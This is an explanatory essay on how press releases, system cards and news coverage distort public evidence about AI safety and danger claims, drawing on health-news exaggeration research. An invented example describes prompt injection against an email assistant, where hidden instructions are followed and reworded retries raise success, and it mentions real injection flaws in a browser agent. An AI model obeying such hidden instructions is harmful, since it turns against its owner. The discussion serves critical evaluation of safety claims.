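# How public relations shapes the public evidence on AI safety and security

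## How a company's claim becomes public evidence

Public relations (PR) is the work an organisation does to influence how outsiders see it. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a good deal of PR about safety. They publish test results, brief reporters, answer customers' security questionnaires and send papers to lawmakers. Much of this material consists of safety claims, which are statements that an AI product protects against a stated harm or does not cause it. Companies and their critics both make danger claims, which are statements that an AI system, or attackers' use of AI, poses a stated threat.

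Most people who act on these claims never see the test behind them. A security manager reads a news story or a vendor's summary, and a legislator's aide reads a briefing. Each of these texts is based on an earlier one, and the wording can change every time.

### From internal test to policy paper

In this invented example, a company has an assistant that reads and answers office email. The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the assistant follows them as if they came from its owner. The company's testers send 1,000 such messages, all in English, with an optional filter switched on. The assistant ignores the hidden instructions in 970 of them. The testers then try 200 more attacks, with up to ten attempts at each, rewording the message after every failure. Of these 200 attacks, 44 (22%) succeed.

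| Text | Who writes it | What a reader finds | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | The company's safety testers | 97% of single attempts fail; 22% of attacks succeed within ten attempts; English only, filter on | |
| System card | Safety researchers, with edits from lawyers and policy staff | 97% resistance with the filter on, "lower" under repeated attempts | The 22% and the language limit are gone |
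| Press release | Communications staff | "Our most secure assistant yet stops 97% of attacks" | The filter and the repeated attempts are gone; a comparison with older products is new |
| News story | A reporter, with an editor's headline | "New AI assistant shuts out hackers" | One type of attack has become hacking in general |
| Buyer's shortlist | A security analyst at a customer | A tick under "protected against prompt injection" | A rate has become a yes |
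| Policy paper | A legislator's aide or think-tank analyst | "Leading assistants now withstand such attacks", with the news story as the source | One product has become an industry |

No one has to lie for this to happen. The 97% figure is still correct when it reaches the news story, but each writer along the way has left out something that the next reader did not seem to need.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document an AI company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), publishing the results of pre-release tests in such a card has become common practice. The company still decides how much detail to include. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, allows published results and safeguards to be "redacted or summarized where necessary" (quoted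 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Such a rule is reasonable because a full account of a successful attack would help the next attacker, but a reader of the card cannot tell whether a particular cut protects the public or the company.

Organisations write press releases for journalists to turn into news stories. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) checked several model announcements against the underlying scores and concluded that specific claims about test results are almost always correct, but headline claims are often misleading. For example, when Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with GPT-4 scores that OpenAI had published in March 2023. OpenAI had since released better versions, and one of them scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the tests run on both. Chan did not attribute the outdated comparison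 to deceit, and thought from experience that Claude 3 was slightly better anyway. These comparisons measured ability, but a company reporting on safety also chooses the tests, the methods and the rival models.

Journalists use press releases because they save work. In 1982 the communications scholar Oscar Gandy called such ready-made material, which also includes arranged interviews, an "information subsidy". In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (2008), Lewis, Williams and Franklin tried to measure how much British newsrooms depend on it. They took 2,207 domestic stories from five national newspapers over two weeks in 2006 and searched for the press releases and news agency reports behind them. About 60% of the stories came wholly or mainly from these sources. One *Daily Mail* article on a hay fever vaccine reproduced the drug company's release and added nothing. PR material often reached newspapers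 through the agencies. Of the stories that seemed to come entirely from PR, 47% closely matched agency copy, so a reporter could repeat a company's words without opening its release. The researchers counted only links they could verify, so their figures are minimum estimates.

That was twenty years ago and had nothing to do with AI. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews several studies of AI coverage, including one of the UK press in 2018 in which nearly 60% of articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Cision's *PR Emerges as the Primary Source for Journalists in High-Pressure Newsrooms* (2026), which covers journalism in general, reports that 66% of nearly 2,000 journalists rely on PR material for story ideas. Cision is a PR company, and an Australian news agency's website carried its finding as a press release.

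Buyers who seek a second opinion can run into the company's own words again. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes an index in which seven experts graded nine AI companies on safety using public materials, including the companies' model cards. Asking a chatbot does not avoid the problem either. McCormick (2026), in *What is AI actually reading*, reports an estimate by Muck Rack, a PR software company, that journalism makes up 27% of the sources AI assistants cite. Gandy (2016), in *Toward a Political Economy of Framing*, notes that researchers have studied information subsidies mostly in the media and far less in legislatures and regulatory agencies, so the last row of the table, on the policy paper, has the least evidence behind it.

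### Three distortions

The email assistant is an example of *overstating safety*. Researchers have measured this sort of drift most closely in health news, but Chan gives an AI case in which every published number was right. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, and split the task into five parts. With the model, experts did better on all five parts and students on three. OpenAI reported no significant effect after applying a statistical correction meant for separate, unrelated hypotheses. The correction makes it harder for any one result to count as significant. Chan argues that the parts belonged to a single task, and that adding them together gives a significant effect for people with some expertise. A reader who saw only OpenAI's conclusion would have had no reason to suspect a dispute.

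Claims that *overstate danger* reach the public in the same way. Suppose a security firm gets a model to write working attack code in 3 of 50 attempts, with an expert guiding it, and the resulting headline is that anyone with a laptop can rob a bank. The firm has little reason to complain because it sells protection against such attacks. Campaign groups also supply journalists with material. *Source Credibility as 'Information Subsidy'* (2016), a study of Mexican human rights organisations, describes how a group that has built up trust saves reporters the time they would spend evaluating it as a source. A group that warns about AI can earn the same trust, and reporters would then repeat its errors as easily as a company's. But it would start with a smaller share of PR coverage. Lewis and colleagues traced 38% of the PR material in newspapers to business and 11% to charities and other non-governmental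 organisations.

Press attitudes towards AI seem to vary by place and time. The research that Nielsen reviews, most of which predates the boom in generative AI, found that coverage was led by industry and generally positive. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news now leans disproportionately towards cautionary stories about AI. It also finds that the region's news is more negative in general, so part of the lean has little to do with AI.

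*Leaving out unfavourable results* is harder to spot, because there is no statement to check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them. Nine of the 30 had published scores for ability, often without a safety evaluation alongside. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI. A missing result is ambiguous, because the developer may have run no test, disliked the result, or got a good result and never written it up. Critics leave out results too. For example, a researcher might post three successful attacks without mentioning two hundred that failed.

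### Why outsiders often cannot check

An outsider checking the claim about the email assistant would want the model, the logs and the incident records, all of which the company holds.

Anyone with a subscription can attack the assistant, but they can test only the current product with its current filters, and the company can change it next week. Chan had a similar problem with an older OpenAI model that outside researchers could no longer test. The company's logs would show how often real attacks succeed against customers, and its incident records would show what it already knows. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found them especially secretive about how people use their models after release, and with what effects. The developers tended to publish evaluations, but often with too little detail for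 others to repeat them, and only some let outside evaluators in before release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the index also changed its questions and added companies, so not all of the drop reflects a change in behaviour.

People who compile such indexes work under the same limits. Staufer and colleagues read public documents and ran no experiments. They then asked the companies for corrections and received substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents.

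Outsiders can more easily show that a product has a weakness than that it has none. In 2025 security researchers found several prompt injection flaws in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Staufer and colleagues could find no agent-specific safety evaluation for it. One working attack is enough to refute a claim that an agent "cannot be hijacked", but it provides very little evidence about whether a claimed figure such as 97% is right.

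### How far an announcement should move a reader

If a reader cannot check a claim, the next best option is to ask how likely the company would have been to make it even if it were false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update their belief in the claim, the reader writes the starting belief as odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

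Suppose a buyer has settled what "safe" means (perhaps that fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeds) and starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the assistant is safe. If it is safe, the company would announce this with probability 0.95. If it is not, the company might well make the same announcement, say with probability 0.8, because sales depend on it and the company can choose which results to publish. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.19, so the odds become 1.19 to 1. The announcement therefore raises the buyer's probability that the assistant is safe from 50% to 1.19 / 2.19, or about 54%.

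Suppose an outside laboratory runs a test that safe products pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 20%. A safe product is then 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that the product is safe from 50% to about 82%.

| Evidence | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
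| Company announces "safe" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Company makes no such announcement | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Product passes the outside test | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Product fails the outside test | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 11% |
| Company runs five such tests and publishes one pass | about 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 60% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real product, but the pattern matters more than the exact values. When nearly every company announces that its product is safe, readers learn little from the announcement. They learn more when a company makes none, though a small firm may stay silent because it has no press officer.

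The bottom row shows how selective reporting weakens good evidence. An unsafe product has a 20% chance of passing any one test, but if the company runs five tests with independent results, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A buyer who sees one pass and doesn't know about the other four tests will put the chance that the product is safe at 82%, when it should be 60%.

The same arithmetic applies to claims of danger. If a firm that sells protection would announce a threat with probability 0.9 when the threat is real and 0.7 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is about 1.29. A reader who thought the threat was 50% likely before the announcement should then think it is about 56% likely.

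### Why ten articles can count as one

Suppose the buyer reads ten articles about the assistant, all based on the same press release, and treats each as new evidence. Multiplying by 1.19 ten times gives a ratio of about 5.6 and a belief of 85%, which is higher than the outside test would justify. The buyer's belief should still be 54%. Once the release was out, reporters would have written about it whether or not the assistant was safe, so each article has a likelihood ratio of 1.

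*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers that rely on one wire report would give him a little more evidence, but less than two separate investigations would. Treating such reports as independent is an error that economists call correlation neglect, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes it as a type of double-counting.

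People can find one source repeated across several articles almost as convincing as several different sources. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 Americans invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, plus one pessimistic article. A second group read the same set, except that the four optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, confidence in the optimistic view was 15 points higher in the first group than in the third, and 13 points higher in the second group than in the third.

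Readers had noticed the repeated expert, so inattention does not explain the result. They may have reasonably assumed that four journalists would not all quote a bad source. But the gap shrank to 1 point when the texts were student essays, whose writers were in no position to vet sources. The effect mostly vanished when the story concerned a bear on a school campus, and readers gave much less weight to four reports that traced back to one witness. Readers have to take an expert's word for a prompt injection rate, so safety claims are probably more like claims about the economy than reports of a bear.

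Software that reads on a buyer's behalf may not help. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents sharing a feed of information accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the claim.

An article has a likelihood ratio above 1 when its author made a check that could have gone against the company's claim. Lewis and colleagues found that 87% of the stories they examined rested on a single primary source, and that newspapers made a meaningful attempt to check or add context in fewer than one in five of those cases. They describe an exception involving an online finance company that publicised its mortgages by paying for research purporting to show that young people were growing impatient. Newspapers ran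 the release almost unchanged, but BBC radio put the company's owner on air with a psychologist, who criticised both the findings and the use of hasty research for publicity. If a reporter who phoned the email assistant's customers would run a favourable story with probability 0.9 when the product is safe and 0.6 when it is not, that story would have a ratio of 1.5. Combined with the announcement, it would raise the buyer's probability that the product is safe to about 64%.

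## How exaggeration passes from press releases into news

The best measurements of how claims become exaggerated on their way to the public come from health news. A health story is usually based on a press release, which is based on a published paper, so researchers can compare the three texts to find where the wording became stronger.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared health-related press releases with the published studies they described and with news stories about the same studies. The researchers collected 462 releases issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011 and found 668 related print and online news stories. Reading and coding one set of paper, release and stories took three to four hours.

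### What the 2014 study measured

In this work, a statement is exaggerated if it is stronger than the corresponding statement in the peer-reviewed paper. The coders did not assess whether the paper itself was right.

The coders looked for three kinds of exaggeration. The first was advice, which they graded from none, through hints and recommendations to doctors, up to direct instructions to the reader. The second was causal claims drawn from correlations. If people who drink more wine get more cancer, the cause may be the wine or something else about the drinkers. The coders rated the headline and first two sentences of each release and story on a seven-step scale, which ranks "associated with" below "might increase" and "might increase" below "increases". The third was claims about people based on research on animals, cells or simulations. Here the coders checked whether each text described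 the research as if its subjects had been people.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | Stories that contained it, after a release that did | Stories that contained it, after a release that did not | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 (15 to 211) |

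The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The last interval is very wide because that row is based on only 115 stories.

The advice row covers 360 stories, of which 172 followed a release with exaggerated advice and 188 followed one without it. Exaggerated advice appeared in 58% of the first group, or about 100 stories, and 17% of the second, or about 32. So roughly three quarters of the stories with exaggerated advice followed a release that had already exaggerated it.

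The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For stories that followed an exaggerated release, the odds of exaggeration were 58 to 42, or about 1.4. For the others, they were 17 to 83, or about 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 6.7. The published figure is 6.5 because the researchers used unrounded numbers and accounted for some stories sharing a release.

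Exaggeration was 3.4 times as likely (58% against 17%), although the odds ratio was 6.5, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. The gap between the two measures widens when an event is common, so the odds ratio of 56 for animal research corresponds to exaggeration that was about nine times as likely, not 56 times.

Reporters would presumably have exaggerated some of the stories even if every release had been cautious, so the three-quarters figure overstates the share of exaggeration that cautious releases would have prevented. At the 17% rate, reporters would still have exaggerated about 29 of the 172 stories. Cautious releases would then have prevented about 71 of the 132 exaggerated stories, a little over half, if the releases caused the difference.

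### Whether exaggeration pays

A press officer might exaggerate to get more coverage. Sumner and colleagues expected exaggerated releases to get more, but found no clear evidence that they did. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% got at least one news story, against 52% of the others. The figures were 57% and 50% for causal claims, and 50% and 43% for animal research. None of these differences was statistically significant, but all three favored the exaggerated releases by seven points, and the confidence intervals range from a modest loss to a gain of more than 20 points.

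Later studies gave mixed results on whether exaggerated press releases get more news coverage. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, repeated the original study with 534 releases from eight leading journals. Releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the others (34% against 53%), while those with exaggerated causal claims got somewhat more (66% against 49%), though the second difference could be due to chance. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, took a new sample of 348 releases from the original 20 universities and again found that exaggerated releases got slightly more coverage, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also describe a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues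 in which exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

Bratton and colleagues conclude that exaggeration appears to bring no benefit in coverage, which is a little stronger than the data support. A large benefit looks unlikely, at least in British health news, but a small one would be hard to detect in samples of this size. They also cite an experiment that avoids the problem of comparing different studies. Trainee journalists judged sets of releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat, and neither seemed to affect their choices. Their most common reasons for picking a release were the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

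### What held up in later samples

The 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues was observational, so it cannot show that exaggeration in a press release caused exaggeration in the news story. Some papers may lead press officers and reporters to exaggerate independently. For example, a study of chocolate and heart disease might tempt a press officer to write that chocolate protects the heart, and might tempt a reporter who never read the release to write the same. The results on coverage have the same weakness. If press officers exaggerate most when a paper is dull, exaggeration could increase coverage even though exaggerated and accurate releases received equal coverage.

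Repeating the study cannot remove these doubts, but it can show whether the pattern arose by chance. The pattern for advice may have done so, because Bratton and colleagues did not find it in their sample. There, 49% of news stories exaggerated advice when the press release had done so, compared with 60% when it had not. This difference was not statistically significant, and it ran opposite to the original pattern. The worked example above is therefore useful for explaining odds ratios, but it is weak evidence about advice.

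Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. Press officers told them they sometimes feel a duty to add sensible advice. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the release warns people not to overindulge, the coders have to count the warning as exaggerated advice because it wasn't in the paper. A paper for doctors and a story for patients should also give advice in different words.

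The link for causal claims has been much more stable.

| Study | Releases | Stories with exaggerated causal claims, after a release that had them | After a release that did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, 2014 | UK universities, 2011 | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Sumner and colleagues, 2016 | Eight journals, 2011 | 80% | 26% | 11 |
| Bratton and colleagues, 2019 | UK universities, 2014 and 2015 | 82% | 16% | 24 |

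The link for animal research also held in the 2019 study. News stories stretched animal results to people 72% of the time when the press release did so, and 9% of the time when it did not. But the share of releases that did this fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in the new sample. Many of the universities had by then signed an agreement to mention animal research openly in their press releases. Some of the earlier "exaggeration" may have been an attempt to avoid drawing attention to animal laboratories.

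How much exaggeration a study finds depends on which changes in wording it counts. Readers in a separate experiment did not consistently treat "might cause" as stronger than "linked to" or "associated with". *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of 2011 releases with exaggerated causal claims fell from 33% to 19% when researchers stopped counting changes between such phrases. Exaggeration in releases was still linked to exaggeration in news stories.

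That paper also compared the first half of 2014 with the first half of 2015, just after the original study had attracted wide attention. Causal overstatement fell from 28% to 13% in press releases. The authors do not claim credit, since 2014 may just have been a bad year. In news stories, the fall was smaller, from 30% to 20%, and not statistically significant. They show why the fall in the news should be smaller. If 70% of overstated releases and 15% of the others lead to overstated stories, then when 28% of releases are overstated, the share of overstated stories should be 0.70 × 28 + 0.15 × 72, or about 30%. When 13% are overstated, it should be about 22%. A 15-point fall in the releases therefore produces only an 8-point fall in the news, because some reporters tone down overstated releases and others exaggerate careful ones.

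Studies of new subjects still find press releases that exaggerate the research. *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (Eagle and Sherry, 2026) examined 61 university releases about a brain disease found in people with repeated head injuries, including American football players. In 39 of them, the language was more causal than in the paper's abstract. The method is cruder than hand coding because it averages preset scores for words on a list ("cause" and "increase" score two, "linked" scores one). The release with the worst score contained only one word from the list.

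### A trial that changed the wording

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to alter the press releases themselves. Nine UK press offices at journals, universities and funders sent them drafts shortly before publication, and the analysis included 312 of them. The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups.

For press releases in the first group, the researchers suggested changes to make the headline and main claims fit the evidence. They suggested "may" or "is linked to" for correlational studies and direct causal language for experiments. For the second group, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect, such as a warning that it was observational. The third group received both kinds of suggestion. For the fourth, a control group, they suggested only a synonym, such as "drink"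 for "beverage". Press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. Coders who did not know which group a release belonged to then read 2,257 resulting news items.

Adams and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis compares releases by the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever the press office did next. This keeps the benefit of randomisation, because the groups should differ only by chance and by the suggestions. An as-treated analysis compares releases by the words journalists eventually saw, which loses that benefit and leaves it with the same weakness as the earlier observational studies.

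| What the news contained | Intention-to-treat: suggestion made v not made | As-treated: wording in the release v not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline that fits the evidence | 56% v 52% | 60% v 32% |
| Main claim that fits the evidence | 62% v 60% (not significant) | 67% v 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% v 10% (not significant) | 20% v under 1% |

A reader who saw only the right-hand column would think careful releases transform the news, while one who saw only the middle column would think they barely matter.

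The gap arose mainly because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many press offices had already become more careful before the researchers suggested any changes, and they accepted only 60% of the suggestions on main claims and 41% of those on headlines. In the final releases, about 91% of main claims fitted the evidence where the researchers had been assigned to suggest changes, compared with about 82% where they had not, so the trial tested the effect of only a nine-point difference.

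The two columns are roughly compatible. In the as-treated analysis, the news was 28 points more likely to carry a fitting claim when the release's main claim was fitting. If that link were entirely causal, a nine-point difference between the groups of releases should produce a difference of about 2.5 points in the news. The trial found a two-point difference, which is about what a real effect would produce but also small enough to be chance. The case that releases shape the news still rests mostly on the observational link and on the fact that journalists are known to read releases.

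The trial is more reassuring about coverage, since 55% of releases made the news whether or not changes to their claims were suggested. Releases with an explicit statement about cause and effect made the news more often than those without one (66% against 52%), but only in the as-treated comparison. Press offices may take more trouble over papers they expect to attract attention, which could explain the difference.

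The last row of the table matters most to anyone writing a release about a product's limits. Reporters almost never added a statement about cause and effect, but when the release contained one, a fifth of the stories did too. Sumner and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 when they pooled 996 releases and 1,250 stories. Only about one release in seven contained a caveat to its advice or causal claims, but the odds of a caveat in the news were more than nine times as high when the release had one.

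### Spin that begins in the paper

All these studies compare later claims with the paper, so they miss exaggeration in the paper itself. Bratton and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 40% of the papers reporting correlational research in their sample made causal claims. A press release that repeated such a claim would count as accurate.

In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) looked for spin in 70 press releases about randomised trials of treatments. They define spin as reporting that emphasises the benefit of the treatment, whether or not the writer means to mislead. Researchers normally choose a trial's main outcome in advance, and spin includes not mentioning that the result for this outcome was not statistically significant, or drawing attention to a subgroup of patients who did better. It also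 includes treating the lack of a significant difference between two treatments as proof that they work equally well. Readers of AI safety tests have to watch for a similar mistake, since "no significant effect" on a dangerous ability can mean that the test was too small to detect one.

The researchers found spin in the conclusions of 40% of the abstracts and in 47% of the releases. Spin appeared in 93% of releases when the abstract contained it, and in 17% when the abstract did not. For 41 of the trials, they also found a news item. In that group, 19 releases contained spin, of which 16 repeated it from the abstract and three introduced it.

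To test whether spin changed readers' conclusions, the researchers had separate pairs of assessors judge each treatment from the full paper and from the release. Assessors rated 54% of the treatments beneficial from the papers and 79% from the releases. Most of the difference came from trials whose results were judged neutral, which fell from 18 of the 70 to two. Identifying spin takes judgement, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately well before they settled their differences, but the treatment ratings came from people who had not seen the other text.

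Nobody can tell who introduced the spin in a news story without checking each step from the scientific article to the press release to the news. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health News* reports at least one instance of spin in 88% of 130 news items, but does not trace whether it came from the journalists or the scientific articles. Scientists usually help to draft university press releases and approve them, so it would also be wrong to blame press officers alone. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists.

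### How much reporters take from releases

Exaggeration can pass from press releases into news only if reporters rely on the releases, and science reporters do. *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research* found that US media covered 70% of archaeology papers with a release on EurekAlert!, a US service that distributes science releases, and 22% of those without one. Institutions probably write releases for their most interesting papers, which would explain part of the difference.

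Reporters also take quotes from releases. *Irish Media Coverage of COVID-19 Evidence-Based Research Reports From One National Agency* found that 58% of the news quotes from the agency's researchers came from its press releases. Aerts (2026) reports in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* that 48% of June's releases on PR Newswire, a large distribution service, contained AI-generated text. Aerts was writing for Pangram Labs, which produced the figure. If chatbots tend to overstate research, they could introduce exaggeration before a journalist is involved.

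Reporters rarely make the most obvious check, which is to call an outside expert. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) combined the 2011 British data with a Dutch sample from 2015. Nearly every British release included a quote, usually from a study author, but only 7.5% of the British stories and 7.0% of the Dutch ones contained a new quote from an independent expert. The odds of an exaggerated causal claim were 2.6 times as high in stories without such a quote. The expert may have talked the reporter out of the exaggeration, or reporters who had time to call an expert may also have had time to read the paper.

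Press releases and news stories can also leave out facts that the paper reported. Sumner, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases*, checked whether readers learn who paid for a study. In their 2011 sample, 94% of papers named a source of funding, but only 29% of releases and 9% of news stories did. About a quarter of the papers declared that an author had a conflict of interest, such as paid work for a company, but almost no release or story mentioned this. Stories named the funder 22% of the time when the release had done so, and 7% when it had not. Stories seem to repeat a release's warnings about the evidence at a similar rate, perhaps one story in five.

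### Who prompts and supplies AI news

Nobody has traced AI news stories back through press releases to their source documents on a similar scale. Most studies of AI news count topics and sources or judge tone.

The best-known figures are old and come from *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen on eight months of AI reporting in six UK news outlets. It found that industry news prompted most of the articles and that industry was the largest single group of sources. Nielsen later gave industry's share as 33% of unique sources, almost twice that of academia. The outlets often presented AI as a solution to public problems and paid little attention to disputes about its effects. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination.

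Critics of industry hype can write exaggerated headlines too. The Reuters Institute's press release for the factsheet was headlined *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. This fits the finding about articles but overstates the finding about sources, since two thirds of them came from outside industry.

Company leaders seem to have become more prominent since then. A summary of *AI hype in journalism*, which draws on studies from several countries, reports that earlier stories about automation mostly quoted government officials and administrators, and that technology executives replaced them once "AI" became the usual label. News organisations can also benefit from the label. The Associated Press, for example, rebranded existing automation projects as AI, according to the same summary.

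News coverage of AI is also concentrated on a few firms. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation and Anthropic’s ‘good guy’ play isn’t changing that*, by the media-monitoring company Carma, covers 12,000 articles from 2025. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk together received 60% of the coverage of AI leaders. These shares suggest whose announcements reach the most readers, but they don't show whether the articles were flattering or whether reporters checked anything.

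### Coverage is more critical than its reputation

Many press critics call AI journalism hype, and the older research gives them a good deal of support. Nielsen cites a Canadian project that found very few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 studies that found coverage was mostly positive and framed AI in economic terms.

Newer studies are less one-sided. Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Groningen read AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with systems such as ChatGPT, but also much tension and doubt about where the technology was heading. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and reported on struggles among governments, companies, experts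 and citizens. *Less hype, more drama* is itself a university press release about a peer-reviewed article, so the previous pages' caution about press releases applies to it too.

The Manchester author, João Magalhães, also criticises journalists. The newspapers treated the spread of AI as unavoidable, even when they worried about it, and Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology companies. On this view, a story full of misgivings can still help the industry, because it leaves out the option of not adopting the product.

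*The Many Morals of AI* also cites earlier work finding that AI news has grown more negative, particularly in North America. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, in which worries about losing control of AI grew alongside hopes for its use in areas such as healthcare. Journalists also uncover problems that companies did not announce. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, come from newspaper articles. The press is therefore one of the few checks on what companies leave out, but harms that no reporter notices may never be recorded.

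The two groups of studies disagree partly because they cover different dates and different outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how news in different countries covers AI risks, and nearly half the articles in its sample came from the United States. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* were the three largest American sources, and *The Guardian* alone supplied 38% of the British articles. A conclusion about "the media" from such a sample depends heavily on a few newsrooms. A study of three prestigious national papers may instead overstate how critical the news is, since their reporters probably have more time to be critical than most.

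Negative coverage can also be careless. Suppose a chief executive tells a reporter that the company's next model could help attackers shut down a power grid, and the reporter writes it up with an alarming headline and no second source. A study of tone would count the story as critical of AI, even though it repeats a company's unchecked claim. Nielsen cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who objects to stories that lead with speculative claims about human extinction and push aside present harms such as discrimination. The newer studies are evidence against the view that AI coverage is simply cheerful, but they provide much less evidence about how often reporters check what they are told.

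### No paper to compare with

Some research findings about health news probably apply to AI news too. Reporters in both fields work under time pressure and find ready-made quotes in press releases. If a release about an AI product leaves out the limits of a test, few reporters are likely to add them.

The percentages from the health studies do not apply to AI announcements, because each one depends on a paper that passed peer review before the press office wrote about it. An AI announcement often has no such paper. It may come with a system card, but the company that wrote the release also wrote the card. Sometimes the release or a blog post is the only document.

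In the invented example of the email assistant, the system card described resistance to repeated attacks only as "lower", without giving their 22% success rate. A coder comparing the press release with the card would notice that the release left out repeated attempts, but could not know that the card had left out the 22%. If the company had also omitted repeated attempts from the card, the coder would score the release as perfectly accurate. A company could therefore reduce its measured exaggeration by putting the strong claim in the card first.

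Peer review does not always prevent exaggeration, as the spin in trial abstracts shows. But Yavchitz and colleagues could find that spin because the papers reported the trials' main results, including those that were not statistically significant. A system card can leave out unfavourable figures.

AI claims would also need a different scale. The seven steps from "associated with" to "causes" suit a study of wine and cancer, but most safety claims are about how well a product performed and under what conditions. A scale for these might start with a rate for a named attack under stated settings, move up to resistance to that type of attack in general, then to protection against hackers, and end with "safe". A matching scale for danger claims could run from an attack that worked in a laboratory with expert help to one that anyone could carry out. Researchers could apply both scales to the release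 and the news stories, and to statements by campaign groups and security firms as well as AI companies. To measure any exaggeration introduced before the system card, they would need the test report.

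## What AI companies publish about the safety of their models

With no peer-reviewed paper to consult, the best a reader can usually do is compare an AI company's documents with one another. A company normally launches a model with an announcement for customers and reporters, and a system card for people who want the test results. A safety framework underlies both documents. It is the company's standing policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. Executives and staff also make statements in their own words in press briefings, at conferences and on social media.

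Readers should be able to use the framework to interpret the scores in the card. If a model solves 70% of a set of hacking exercises, a reader needs to know whether the company would have started to worry at 50% or at 90%. Some companies also publish a longer argument. Anthropic, for example, explains in its Risk Reports why it believes the chance of a catastrophe from its models is low.

### Two claims and the documents behind them

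In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made the company's own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic also gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions.

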